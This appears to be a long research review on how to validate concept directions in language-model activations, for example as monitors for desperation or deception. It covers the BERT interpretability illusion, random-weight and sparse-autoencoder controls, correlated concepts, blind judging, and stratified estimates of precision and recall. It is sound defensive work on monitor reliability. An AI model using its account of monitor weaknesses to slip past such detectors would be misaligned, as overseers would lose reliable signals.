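The judge gave each span a 2 if it clearly matched the concept it was marked for, a 1 if the match was uncertain and a 0 if it didn't match. A text counted as a verified example if at least one span marked for the right concept received a 2.

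All 1,036 pairs had at least one verified example in every model family, and most had many. The table shows how many pairs had at least a given number of verified examples in whichever corpus yielded more for that pair. Each pair had up to 256 candidate texts per corpus.

| Verified examples | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1,036 | 1,036 | 1,036 |
| At least 16 | 1,025 | 1,026 | 1,030 |
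| At least 64 | 920 | 934 | 953 |

Broad contrasts of style, such as formal versus casual, had the most examples, while specialised coding concepts and tactics for attacking AI systems had the fewest.

The judge assessed about 265,000 candidates in each run, where a text counts once for each concept it appeared under. Between 49.1% and 54.1% of the candidates had at least one verified span, which is about 63 to 69 of the 128 top texts for each concept on average.

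### One good example or a good list

Every pair had an example, which shows that the directions can find their concepts in natural text. About half the candidates passed, which indicates how likely a text near the top of the list is to contain the concept. A direction can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If 2 of the top 128 texts for "desperate" described desperate people and the other 126 were shop notices, the direction would have an example but would still need a different name.

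The first question is also much more sensitive to a few mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of texts that don't contain the concept, there is a 72% chance that it accepts at least one of 128 such texts. Each pair had up to 512 candidates per model family across both concepts and both corpora, and with 512 the chance is above 99%. Occasional errors explain the higher counts less easily, because a 1% error rate would yield two or three false examples among 256 texts, far short of 64.

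A stricter count requires an example at both ends of a direction. In each run, 1,000 to 1,027 of the 1,036 pairs met this standard. This matters for monitoring because an alarm usually depends on one end. For example, verified honest passages alone don't help a team watching for deception.

Accepting a text because one span passes makes both results look better than a stricter rule would. Suppose a text has five marked spans for the right concept, and each has an independent 13% chance of passing. Then about half of such texts will pass, even though the judge rejects 87% of the spans. Real spans in the same text aren't independent, and some texts have fewer than five, so this calculation doesn't estimate the actual share of texts that pass. But it shows that half the texts can contain a verified span even when most of the highlighted material is irrelevant. Reporting the share of accepted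 spans as well as accepted texts would show whether this is the case.

The marking rule can also reject good texts. The five marked tokens can come from either end of the direction, so if the direction's ordinary readings are slightly negative, all five may be negative. A text chosen for its positive readings would then have no span marked for the right concept and couldn't pass. Punctuation is another problem, because the judge has to give a 0 to spans of generic wording or punctuation. A full stop may carry the signal for a long sentence, but the span shows only the last few words of it.

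A match rate of about half isn't necessarily poor, either. If only 20 of 128,000 web texts discuss errors in computer memory, even a perfect direction will match on only 20 of the top 128 passages, or 16%. But nearly every web page is somewhat formal or somewhat casual, so a high match rate for a common concept like formality might be no better than the rate for randomly chosen pages.

Separating these cases requires a baseline, which Scherbakov and colleagues didn't report for the retrieval test, although they used random directions as controls in other experiments. Giving the judge randomly chosen texts would show how common each concept is in the corpus. Giving it the top texts from random directions would show how often a list passes when the direction has no particular meaning. If 50% of the top texts for a concept passed, the direction would be very informative if 1% of random texts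 also passed, but only slightly better than chance if 40% did. Readers can't tell from the published average which case applies to any one concept.

### Near-perfect scores on stories

The same directions did far better on synthetic stories. Besides testing directions on stories by a new writer model, Scherbakov and colleagues built directions without one language or genre, then tested them on the stories left out. The results were just as strong as for the new writer model, with a median AUROC across the three model families of 0.997 to 0.999 for a new language and 0.999 to 1.000 for a new genre.

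The story test is easier to pass. The two stories in each pair share characters and a situation, but one expresses the concept and the other its opposite. The direction only has to score the first above the second. Most texts in a corpus express neither. A direction for honesty and deception may separate honest characters from liars perfectly and still give a recipe a high score, because the test included no recipes.

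The stories are also easy to sort by vocabulary. The researchers built a scorer that used only the words and two-word phrases in the English stories, without a language model. Its median AUROC on held-out stories was 0.986. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting errors and in none of the stories about hiding them. A near-perfect AUROC on these stories is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures more than word choice.

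A further test suggests that most of the directions capture more than distinctive words. For ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then rebuilt the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, though one fell to 0.78. However, the researchers noticed that detections in natural text often occurred near words typical of the concept, such as words of apology in the case of "admitting error". A reader could check how much that direction depends on apology by looking further down the ranking for passages where people admit a mistake without apologising, or apologise without admitting one.

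### When a language model is the judge

Nobody could read 265,000 candidates per run, so a study of this size needs an automatic judge. Scherbakov and colleagues adapted their method of testing an interpretation with marked tokens from earlier work on naming the directions of sparse autoencoders. They told the judge that a concept detector had marked the spans and which concept each one was supposed to express, so it wasn't blind. A person given the same instructions would be inclined to find the concept, and a language model may be too.

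This inclination is easy to measure. A researcher can swap the labels on some of the same texts, so that a span marked for honesty is now marked for deception, or attach the definition of an unrelated pair. If the judge still gives many of these spans a 2, its approval means little. A blind version would leave out the marks and ask the judge which concept on a list the text expresses, with "none" as an option.

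The judge also needs checking against people, and the published protocol includes no such comparison. Suppose people label a random sample of the judged texts. Let r be the share of true matches that the judge accepts and f the share of non-matches that it accepts. If m is the true match rate, the judge will accept this share of the texts:

accepted = m·r + (1 − m)·f

Solving for m gives

m = (accepted − f) / (r − f)

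If r = 0.9, f = 0.2 and the judge accepts 50% of the texts, the true match rate is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. The sample must include texts that the judge rejected, because some of them may be true matches that the judge missed. Error rates can differ between concepts. A judge may recognise formality reliably but often misjudge whether a piece of code handles memory safely, so using one correction for all 1,036 pairs could be wrong for many of them.

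The judge may also refuse to assess a text. Every pair had a verified example in five of the six runs, but two pairs had none in the run with Qwen on OpenWebText. One was about safe memory access and memory errors. The other contrasted refusing to generate child sexual abuse material with generating it, and there the judge declined to comment on the text. Both pairs had verified examples in the chat corpus. Counting a refusal as a failed match makes the direction look worse for a reason unrelated to its quality, and refusals are most likely for the dangerous concepts that a safety team most wants to monitor. The researcher should count refusals separately and give those texts to another judge or a trained human reader.

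## Why convincing top passages can mislead

The top passages for a direction can all fit one description even when the direction means nothing. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using an early language model from Google.

### The BERT illusion

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the researchers used that token's final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers, to represent the sentence. Each position in the list is a neuron, so ranking sentences by one neuron is the same as ranking them by dot product with a direction that has a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else.

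Neuron 221's top sentences from the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages described events with an exact date, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Those from the novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had read only one of these lists could have named the neuron with confidence, but the name would have depended on which list they read.

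To see how common this was, the researchers gave pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
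|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were about as strong for random directions, where they covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, as for neurons, where they covered 6.8. Each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for the neurons and about 5% to 31% for the random sentences. The samples are too small to show whether neurons and random directions differ slightly, but the gap between either of them and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance. Sorting text by almost any direction brings similar sentences together, so a shared pattern is poor evidence that the direction is special.

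The exact percentages may not hold for current models. The study covered one model, used one activation per sentence and looked only informally at earlier layers. A scan that scores every token in a long chat could produce clear patterns at a higher or lower rate.

### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each corpus contains a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy. Because the corpora occupy different regions of activation space, the sentences furthest along a direction in one corpus may have little in common with those furthest along it in another.

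Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The top ten for any direction come from the edge of the cloud of activations, and sentences at the edge often have close neighbours there. If a group of questions about song lyrics lies at the edge, it will top the list for many directions unrelated to songs. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most unusual 10% of sentences didn't eliminate the illusion, though, so outliers explain only part of it.

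The annotators were the remaining cause, because people can see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

The researchers also distinguished three ways in which a model might store a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. Moving along it from any starting point leads to more text with the concept.
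- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A **local concept** is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics may sit close together without any direction along which text becomes steadily more mathematical.

To look for global concepts, they sorted the text in each corpus into five groups by how strongly it activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, so some global directions exist, but most of the trends were specific to particular corpora.

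A direction built from stories, such as "desperate", could easily represent a dataset-level concept, and a test on held-out stories couldn't reveal this.

The top passages may even reflect a real pattern that the model does not use. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that receives two numbers, x and y, which always fall on a complicated curve in its data. The model processes the numbers as if they were unrelated, but anyone studying its activations would find the curve and might think it important. Similarly, desperate forum posts could form a cluster in activation space because they share words, even if the model does not use desperation at all.

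### Random models and random autoencoders

Researchers now often use language models to name directions and check the names, a method called automated interpretability. One model reads the top examples and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict where the direction will be active. If these predictions score well, the direction seems to have a meaning. Two newer studies tested this inference by scoring systems in which training played little or no part.

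Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. One version of the copies kept the trained models' vectors for each token, but the copies had otherwise learned nothing about language. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for the small models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in models with a single layer.

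The random models scored well because their directions responded to individual words. One direction, for example, was active on "trainers" in text about tennis coaches, training simulators and running shoes. A random network can do this because it receives the same vector each time a given word appears. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

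A different measure did separate the models. For each direction, let pₜ be the share of its total activation in the top examples that comes from token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

which is 0 bits if one token supplies everything and 4 bits if 16 tokens contribute equally. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some directions combined high entropy with good descriptions. The random models' directions usually had low entropy, and those with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions.

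A researcher can check the "desperate" direction the same way, by noting the highest-scoring token in each of its top 100 passages. If that token is "please" in 90 of them, the direction may only detect that word. A full stop in 90 of them would be inconclusive, because the score at a full stop may reflect the whole sentence.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and instead restricted what the autoencoder could learn. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each direction is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions. In one control, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, training could change the directions, but their cosine similarity with their random starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed.

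These controls scored close to fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying a named concept with a single direction, and 0.73 against 0.72 on attempts to edit one fact without changing others. The nearly random directions had specific descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it may seem to. Let r be the random starting direction and t a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Then

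v = 0.8r + 0.6t

has a cosine of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with t. The activations in the main experiment had 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size. Moving from 0.02 to 0.6 is a lot of learning, so the "nearly random" control doesn't show that random directions are just as good.

The random encoder is closer to a random-direction control for top passages, because the encoder determines which text activates each direction. About 30% of its directions scored above 0.7 on an automated interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5. That is well below the trained result, but a researcher who looked through a few hundred such directions would still find many convincing examples.

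Trained systems can clearly beat random ones when the right answers are known. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which sparse autoencoders were tested on recovering the state of a chess board from a model's activations. The autoencoders scored 0.85 with a trained chess model and 0.01 with a random one. This result favours labelled text over free descriptions for testing a direction.

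### Concepts that occur together

A direction can also represent a real concept but be labeled as a different one. This happens most easily when the two concepts usually appear in the same passages, even if their directions are at right angles.

Take two directions, a and b, and score each activation h on both, so that the scores are a·h and b·h. Let m be the average activation in a corpus. The covariance of the scores measures how far they rise and fall together:

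Cov(a·h, b·h) = E[(a·(h − m)) (b·(h − m))]

= E[aᵀ(h − m)(h − m)ᵀb]

= aᵀΣb

Here E means the average over the corpus, aᵀ is a written as a row, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the corpus. Two directions a and b are at right angles when a·b = 0, but their scores are uncorrelated when aᵀΣb = 0, which depends on the corpus.

Suppose a = (1, 0) stands for money trouble and b = (0, 1) for desperation. In posts from a debt-advice forum, let each score have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8 between them:

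Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], so aᵀΣb = 0.8

The directions are at right angles, but the best linear prediction of one score from the other is

predicted desperation = (covariance / variance of money trouble) × money trouble

so a post with a money-trouble score of 3 has a predicted desperation score of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.4 is higher than about 99% of posts. The spread around the prediction is also small, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so about 95% of posts with a money-trouble score of 3 have desperation scores between 1.2 and 3.6.

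Suppose someone has mistakenly labelled the money-trouble direction "desperate". The top posts in the forum will nearly all be desperate, so a careful reader will approve the label. In a corpus of business news, companies may become insolvent without anyone sounding desperate. If the covariance between money trouble and desperation is 0 there, an article with a money-trouble score of 3 has a predicted desperation score of 0 × 3 = 0, which is the average. The direction is the same in both corpora, but a reader would need the business news to see that the label is wrong.

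Two directions can also have uncorrelated scores when their cosine is far from zero. With the forum's covariance, this is true of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1), whose cosine is about −0.62. The cosine between "desperate" and "money trouble" alone therefore can't show whether a monitor can tell them apart.

The formula also helps to explain why random directions produce patterns. Imagine activations with 100 uncorrelated components, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1. A random direction of length 1 gives each component a squared weight of about 0.01. The variance of its score is then about

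0.01 × 100 + 99 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.99

and the one large component supplies half of it. The random direction's score has a correlation of about 0.71, positive or negative, with that component. If the component separates code from prose, many random directions will have top passages that are all code or all prose.

### How far a label chosen in advance helps

A concept direction has its label before anyone reads the passages, whereas the BERT annotators could accept any pattern they noticed in a neuron's passages. Suppose, for illustration, that a random direction's top passages always show one of 200 equally likely patterns, including desperation. An annotator who accepts any pattern would find one in every direction, but an annotator looking for desperation would find it in only about one direction in 200. The retrieval test on 1,036 concept pairs is also protected against such chance matches,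 because the definitions came before the scan.

This is good evidence that a direction means something, but much weaker evidence that it means exactly what its label says rather than something close. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows this with a simple case. A neuron responds to pictures of dogs and cats but not to bears, monkeys or flamingos. If people see only the pictures that activate it most, "pet" describes all of them, and so does "animal". The top pictures can't show that "animal" is too broad, because they leave out the animals that don't activate the neuron. In the same way, if all the top passages for a direction are desperate, they are probably also unhappy and urgent, so they support all three labels equally well.

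Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test of evaluation methods. They took the correct labels for a neuron, doubled their number by also labelling random inputs, and checked whether the explanation's score dropped, as it should under a good method. The score never dropped when it was the share of top inputs that had the label.

Mixing random inputs with the top ones helped less than one might expect. The correlation between labels and activations dropped for 99.9% of neurons when the researchers used an ordinary sample, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the top 0.2% of inputs. For the "desperate" direction, random passages contain too few near misses, such as descriptions of money trouble without desperation. If these make up 1% of a corpus, 100 random passages will include about one.

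Explanations based only on the highest activations are also easy to manipulate, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) notes from earlier work.

Even with the label fixed, a researcher might try several layers, scoring formulas and corpora and report the combination with the best top passages. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false success, there is a 64% chance of at least one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known 2009 example of this error. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to emotion because they tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper deliberately repeated the error using a BERT model with random weights. Several of the model's components appeared to track whether film reviews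 were positive or negative, but the authors didn't expect these weak correlations to survive a correction.

The protection disappears if the researcher changes the label after reading the passages. Sofroniew and colleagues had good reason to rename their hidden-emotion directions "emotion deflection", but they based that name on the examples, as researchers do when they name BERT neurons. A name chosen this way needs to be tested on text that wasn't used to choose it.

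### Controls for each failure

#### Random and shuffled-label directions

The simplest control is a random vector with no preferred orientation. This control can be too easy to beat, because a direction computed from real activations tends to align with the patterns that vary most in them.

Shuffled labels give a fairer comparison. The researcher keeps the same stories, randomly reassigns the "desperate" and "other" labels, and computes the difference in means again. If the stories are independent, the covariance matrix of the resulting vector is

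Σₛ (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where Σₛ is the covariance of the story activations, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of stories in the two groups. The shuffled directions therefore vary most where the stories do. If each story has a partner with the opposite concept, the researcher should swap labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that the two groups still cover the same situations.

Each control direction has to go through the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer. Suppose that B control directions go through it and k of them match the concept at least as often as the real direction. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this good if the real direction were just another control, is

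p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 controls does as well as the real direction, p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such tests take little compute because they don't require retraining the model.

Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound in the stories, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the confound. If desperate stories have shorter sentences, a direction that tracks sentence length may easily beat all 20 shuffled directions.

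A random-model control tests whether vocabulary alone could produce the convincing top passages. The researcher gives a copy of the model random weights, rebuilds the "desperate" direction from the same stories, and repeats the scan. If the new direction picks out desperate passages almost as well as the trained model's, vocabulary is probably enough for the task. The trained model might still use more than vocabulary, but the top passages would no longer be evidence that it does.

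#### Blind judging

Blind judging helps guard against readers' tendency to see patterns too easily. In one design, the researcher prepares 21 lists of 20 passages each and presents them in random order. One list comes from the "desperate" direction and the other 20 come from shuffled-label directions. A reader who isn't told where the lists came from picks the one that best fits a given definition of desperation. A reader who guesses has a 1 in 21 chance of being right. At least two people should do this separately, since the BERT annotators differed so much.

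Passages that appear on many of the lists are worth checking separately, because they may be unusual texts that score high on almost any direction, like the question about the Dr. Dre lyric.

#### Several corpora

Testing several corpora reveals labels that work in only one of them. The researcher should rank passages separately within each corpus, because one corpus could otherwise fill the whole list. A quicker check, from *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), is to count how many parts of the Pile supply the top passages. In that study, every set of top examples came from at least two parts. According to the paper, the illusion could return if all the examples in a set came from one part.

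Two sources may not be enough, because they can share a confound. For example, desperation might coincide with deadlines in both work emails and technical-support chats. The most useful extra corpus is one where the concept and its most likely alternative appear separately. Business news, for instance, can describe money trouble without desperation. If the label fails on that corpus, it is too broad or wrong.

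#### Near-miss concepts

A near-miss test compares the label directly with its closest rivals. The researcher finds passages with the concept but not the rival, and passages with the rival but not the concept. The search should use keywords or human labels rather than the direction's own scores, which would bias the sample. These average scores are invented:

| | Money trouble | No money trouble |
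|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Not desperate | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Adding desperation to a passage raises the score by 0.5 on average (0.4 when there is money trouble and 0.6 when there isn't). Adding money trouble raises it by 2.0 on average (1.9 in desperate passages and 2.1 in the others). The direction responds four times as strongly to money trouble as to desperation, so "desperate" is the wrong name for it, even if desperate people wrote all of its top 100 passages in a debt-advice forum.

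## Estimating errors across the whole range of scores

A direction that passes these controls will still misclassify some passages, and the number of errors depends on the score threshold at which a monitoring team acts. A team that wants to catch most desperate users has to flag passages ranked far below the top 100, which nobody has read yet.

### A rare concept in a million passages

Suppose a corpus has a million passages, and 1,000 of them express desperation. Their scores follow a bell curve centred on 3, the other passages' scores follow one centred on 0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. This direction is very good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.98.

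| Flag scores above | Desperate passages flagged | Other passages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 67 | 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 3 | 500 | 1,349 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 841 | 22,727 | 3.6% | 84% |

About 92 of the 100 highest-scoring passages contain desperation. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches half the cases, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged passages are then false positives.

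With 999 other passages for every desperate one, the odds that a passage with a score of exactly s is desperate are

odds = (1/999) × e^(3s − 4.5)

which is about 8 to 1 in favour at 4.5, even at 3.8, and 11 to 1 against at 3. A passage that only just reaches a threshold of 3 therefore has an 8% chance of being desperate, well below the 27% average for everything above the threshold.

Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, and checking only the top-ranked passages won't show the difference. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 desperate passages are so understated that they score like ordinary text. The top 100 would still contain about 85 desperate passages, but recall at a threshold of 3 would drop from 50% to 35%.

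### Labelling by score band

The remedy is to label passages at every level of score, not just the top. The researcher

1. divides the range of scores into bands,
2. draws a random sample from each band,
3. has readers label the samples without seeing the scores, and
4. multiplies the share of matches in each sample by the size of its band.

If band s contains N_s passages, and readers find r_s matches among the n_s they label, the estimated number of matches in the band is

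M_s = N_s × r_s / n_s

Adding up the bands gives the three error figures:

prevalence = (sum of M_s over all bands) / (number of passages)

precision = (sum of M_s over flagged bands) / (number of flagged passages)

recall = (sum of M_s over flagged bands) / (sum of M_s over all bands)

Here is how this might look for the million passages, with invented labels close to what one would expect:

| Score | Passages | Labelled | Desperate | Estimated total |
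|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 190 | 190 | 159 | 159 |
| 3 to 4 | 1,658 | 300 | 62 | 343 |
| 2 to 3 | 21,720 | 1,000 | 16 | 348 |
| 1 to 2 | 135,905 | 1,000 | 1 | 136 |
| Below 1 | 840,527 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

An estimated 986 passages are desperate, a prevalence of about 0.1%. At a threshold of 3, precision is 502/1,848 (27%) and recall is 502/986 (51%).

If a researcher labelled 100 passages from each band and pooled the results without the weights, the estimates would be badly wrong, with precision above 3 at about 52% and recall at about 98%. *Agile Modeling* (2023) leaves out the weights when testing image classifiers because the unweighted sample has a useful balance of positives and negatives and many hard cases. Unweighted results are fine for comparing two detectors, but they don't show how either would perform on real traffic.

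#### Where to spend the labels

For a fixed number of labels, the most precise estimate of the total comes from sampling each band in proportion to

N_s × √(p_s(1 − p_s))

where p_s is the share of matches in the band. In this example, about 70% of the labels should go to passages scoring below 2, even though only one in 6,000 of those is desperate. With 3,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated total would be about 220 passages, compared with about 580 for a simple random sample.

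Nobody knows the shares p_s in advance, so Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, suggest labelling a small pilot sample from each band and using it to allocate the rest. They add an imaginary match and non-match to each pilot sample, so that a band with no matches in the pilot still gets some of the remaining labels. In a simulation on 1.7 million news comments, their best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst did no better than random. A poor classifier makes the bands less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels.

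Wei and colleagues also recommend bands with equal numbers of items, but 5.9% of the comments in their main test were toxic. Desperation is rarer in this example, and ten equal bands would put every score above 1.28 into a single band, so the top band needs splitting further.

Sampling by score band tends to improve estimates of recall more than estimates of precision. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and repeating the draw 1,000 times. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and the spread of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036.

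### Why recall is harder to estimate

Estimating precision only requires readers to label flagged passages. Labeling a random 400 of the 1,848 passages that score above 3 would give an estimate within about four percentage points. Recall also depends on the passages that the direction missed. Here there are 500 of those among 998,152 unflagged passages, or about one in 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged passages has a 61% chance of containing none of them, which would make the estimated recall 100%.

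*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same problem in searches for legal documents. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to label fewer unretrieved documents, because they are then less likely to find a relevant one that the search missed. In one of his examples, true recall is 25%, but the estimate averages 31% when the researcher labels 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents.

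Random sampling from the whole corpus avoids that problem but requires a great deal of labelling. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within five points with 95% confidence takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant items. That means labelling about 38,500 items at a prevalence of 1%, and about 385,000 at 0.1%.

Sampling by band reduces the amount of labeling needed, but estimated recall still depends heavily on a few labels in the lowest bands. In the table above, the one desperate passage found between 1 and 2 represents 136 passages. If readers had found none there, estimated recall would have been 59%, and if they had found two, it would have been 45%. A single desperate passage among the 500 labeled passages that scored below 1 would have represented 1,681 passages and cut estimated recall to 19%.

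If n random labels from that band turn up no matches, the true share of matches there could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 500 labels that is 0.6%, or about 5,000 passages, so a recall of 8% is still possible. Showing that the band holds fewer than about 100 desperate passages would take 25,000 labels without a match.

An estimate of recall therefore needs an interval. Webber found that the usual normal approximation often gave intervals that missed the true value too frequently, and recommends simulation instead. For each band:

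1. Draw a plausible share of matches p from the distribution Beta(r + ½, n − r + ½), which is centred near r/n and wider when n is small.
2. Draw the number of matches among the N − n unlabelled passages, giving each one a chance p of being a match.
3. Add the r matches that readers actually found.

The researcher computes recall from these simulated totals, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the table above, the interval runs from about 10% to just under 60%. Nearly all the uncertainty on the low side comes from the band below 1.

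Elusion, a different measure, can be low even when a direction misses many cases. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines it as the share of unflagged items that are relevant, and notes that its users are mostly lawyers. Here elusion is only 0.05%, although the direction misses half the cases.

### Other ways to find missed passages

Some desperate passages may already have labels that don't depend on the direction. For example, users may have asked for urgent help through a separate form, or human reviewers may have marked conversations for another purpose. The share of these passages that score above the threshold estimates recall. This estimate will usually be too high, because the desperation people notice and report tends to be obvious.

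Keyword searches have the same weakness. A search for "evicted" or "nowhere to go" easily finds desperate passages that contain those words, whatever their scores, but misses those that use other words. Wei and colleagues built a filter from the ten words most indicative of toxic comments. It found only 33% of the toxic comments. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, because most comments weren't toxic.

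A second detector, such as a language model with a written definition of desperation, can find passages without those words. Suppose the direction finds 500 true cases and the language model finds 600. If the two miss true cases independently of each other, the share of the model's 600 cases that the direction also finds estimates the direction's recall.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there are 600 openly desperate passages and 400 understated ones. The direction finds 80% of the open cases and 5% of the understated ones, while the language model finds 90% and 15%. The language model therefore finds 600 cases in total. Even if the two detectors' errors are unrelated within each group, the direction will find about 435 of those 600, which gives an estimated recall of 73%. Its true recall is 50%. Both detectors do better on the open cases, so using either one to estimate the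 other's recall gives too high a figure.

The second detector is more useful for defining bands. Webber notes that the overlaps between several searches make natural strata. The researcher can sample separately from passages flagged by both detectors, by only one, and by neither, then weight each group by its size. The low-scoring passages that the language model rates highly form a small group where misses are likely, and the sample of passages flagged by neither detector still covers whatever both missed.

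Another method needs no new labels. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a rule that adds up a classifier's predicted probabilities separately for reviewed and unreviewed documents to estimate how many relevant documents are in each group. Applying this rule to a concept direction would require converting each score into a probability that is accurate even at low scores. Confirming that accuracy would require the labels the researcher hoped to avoid collecting.

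### From top examples to sensitivity

Methods in sparse autoencoder research have changed in much the same way. Unlike concept directions, sparse autoencoder directions have an activation of exactly zero on most text, so researchers can check whether a direction is active without choosing a threshold.

In 2024, research on this mainly concerned how to choose the examples shown to a language model that names the directions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared names based on the top examples with names based on examples from every tenth of the activation range. A model then used each name to pick out 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth, from among 100 others. Names from the top examples were more specific but missed more of the weaker activations. Median accuracy was similar, at 72% for those names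 and 74% for names from the whole range. Sampling the whole range sometimes made names too vague. For one direction related to eating, the name based on random examples had 54% accuracy, barely above guessing, while the name based on the top examples had 89%.

Sampling by activation level has since become common. *DECODE* (2026), for example, takes five examples from each quarter of the activation range. *SAEBench* (2025) tests each name on two top-activating sequences, two sampled in proportion to their activation, and ten random ones.

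The meaning of a direction can also change with its strength. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people four passages that activated a direction to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it, and asked them to find the odd one out. Across 56 directions from a small model, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% at the highest activation levels. Guessing would give 20%. In a second test, all five passages activated the direction, but one did so at a different level. When that passage came from the lowest tenth of activations and the other four from the highest tenth, a language model found it 51% of the time. It should have scored close to 20% if strong and weak activations had meant the same thing.

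Sensitivity, the share of relevant texts on which a direction is active, is the closest equivalent to recall. In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson published an early test of sensitivity in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to each of four concepts. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test. For the other three (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the directions highlighted in an earlier Anthropic study were inactive on most of the snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. For example, the brain science direction was inactive on a snippet about molecules that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue.

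Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got much better results from a different test. They showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activated a direction, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the direction. Most directions did well, but among 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new passages were similar enough to the originals, annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate the direction with the original examples, without knowing which passages had failed. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

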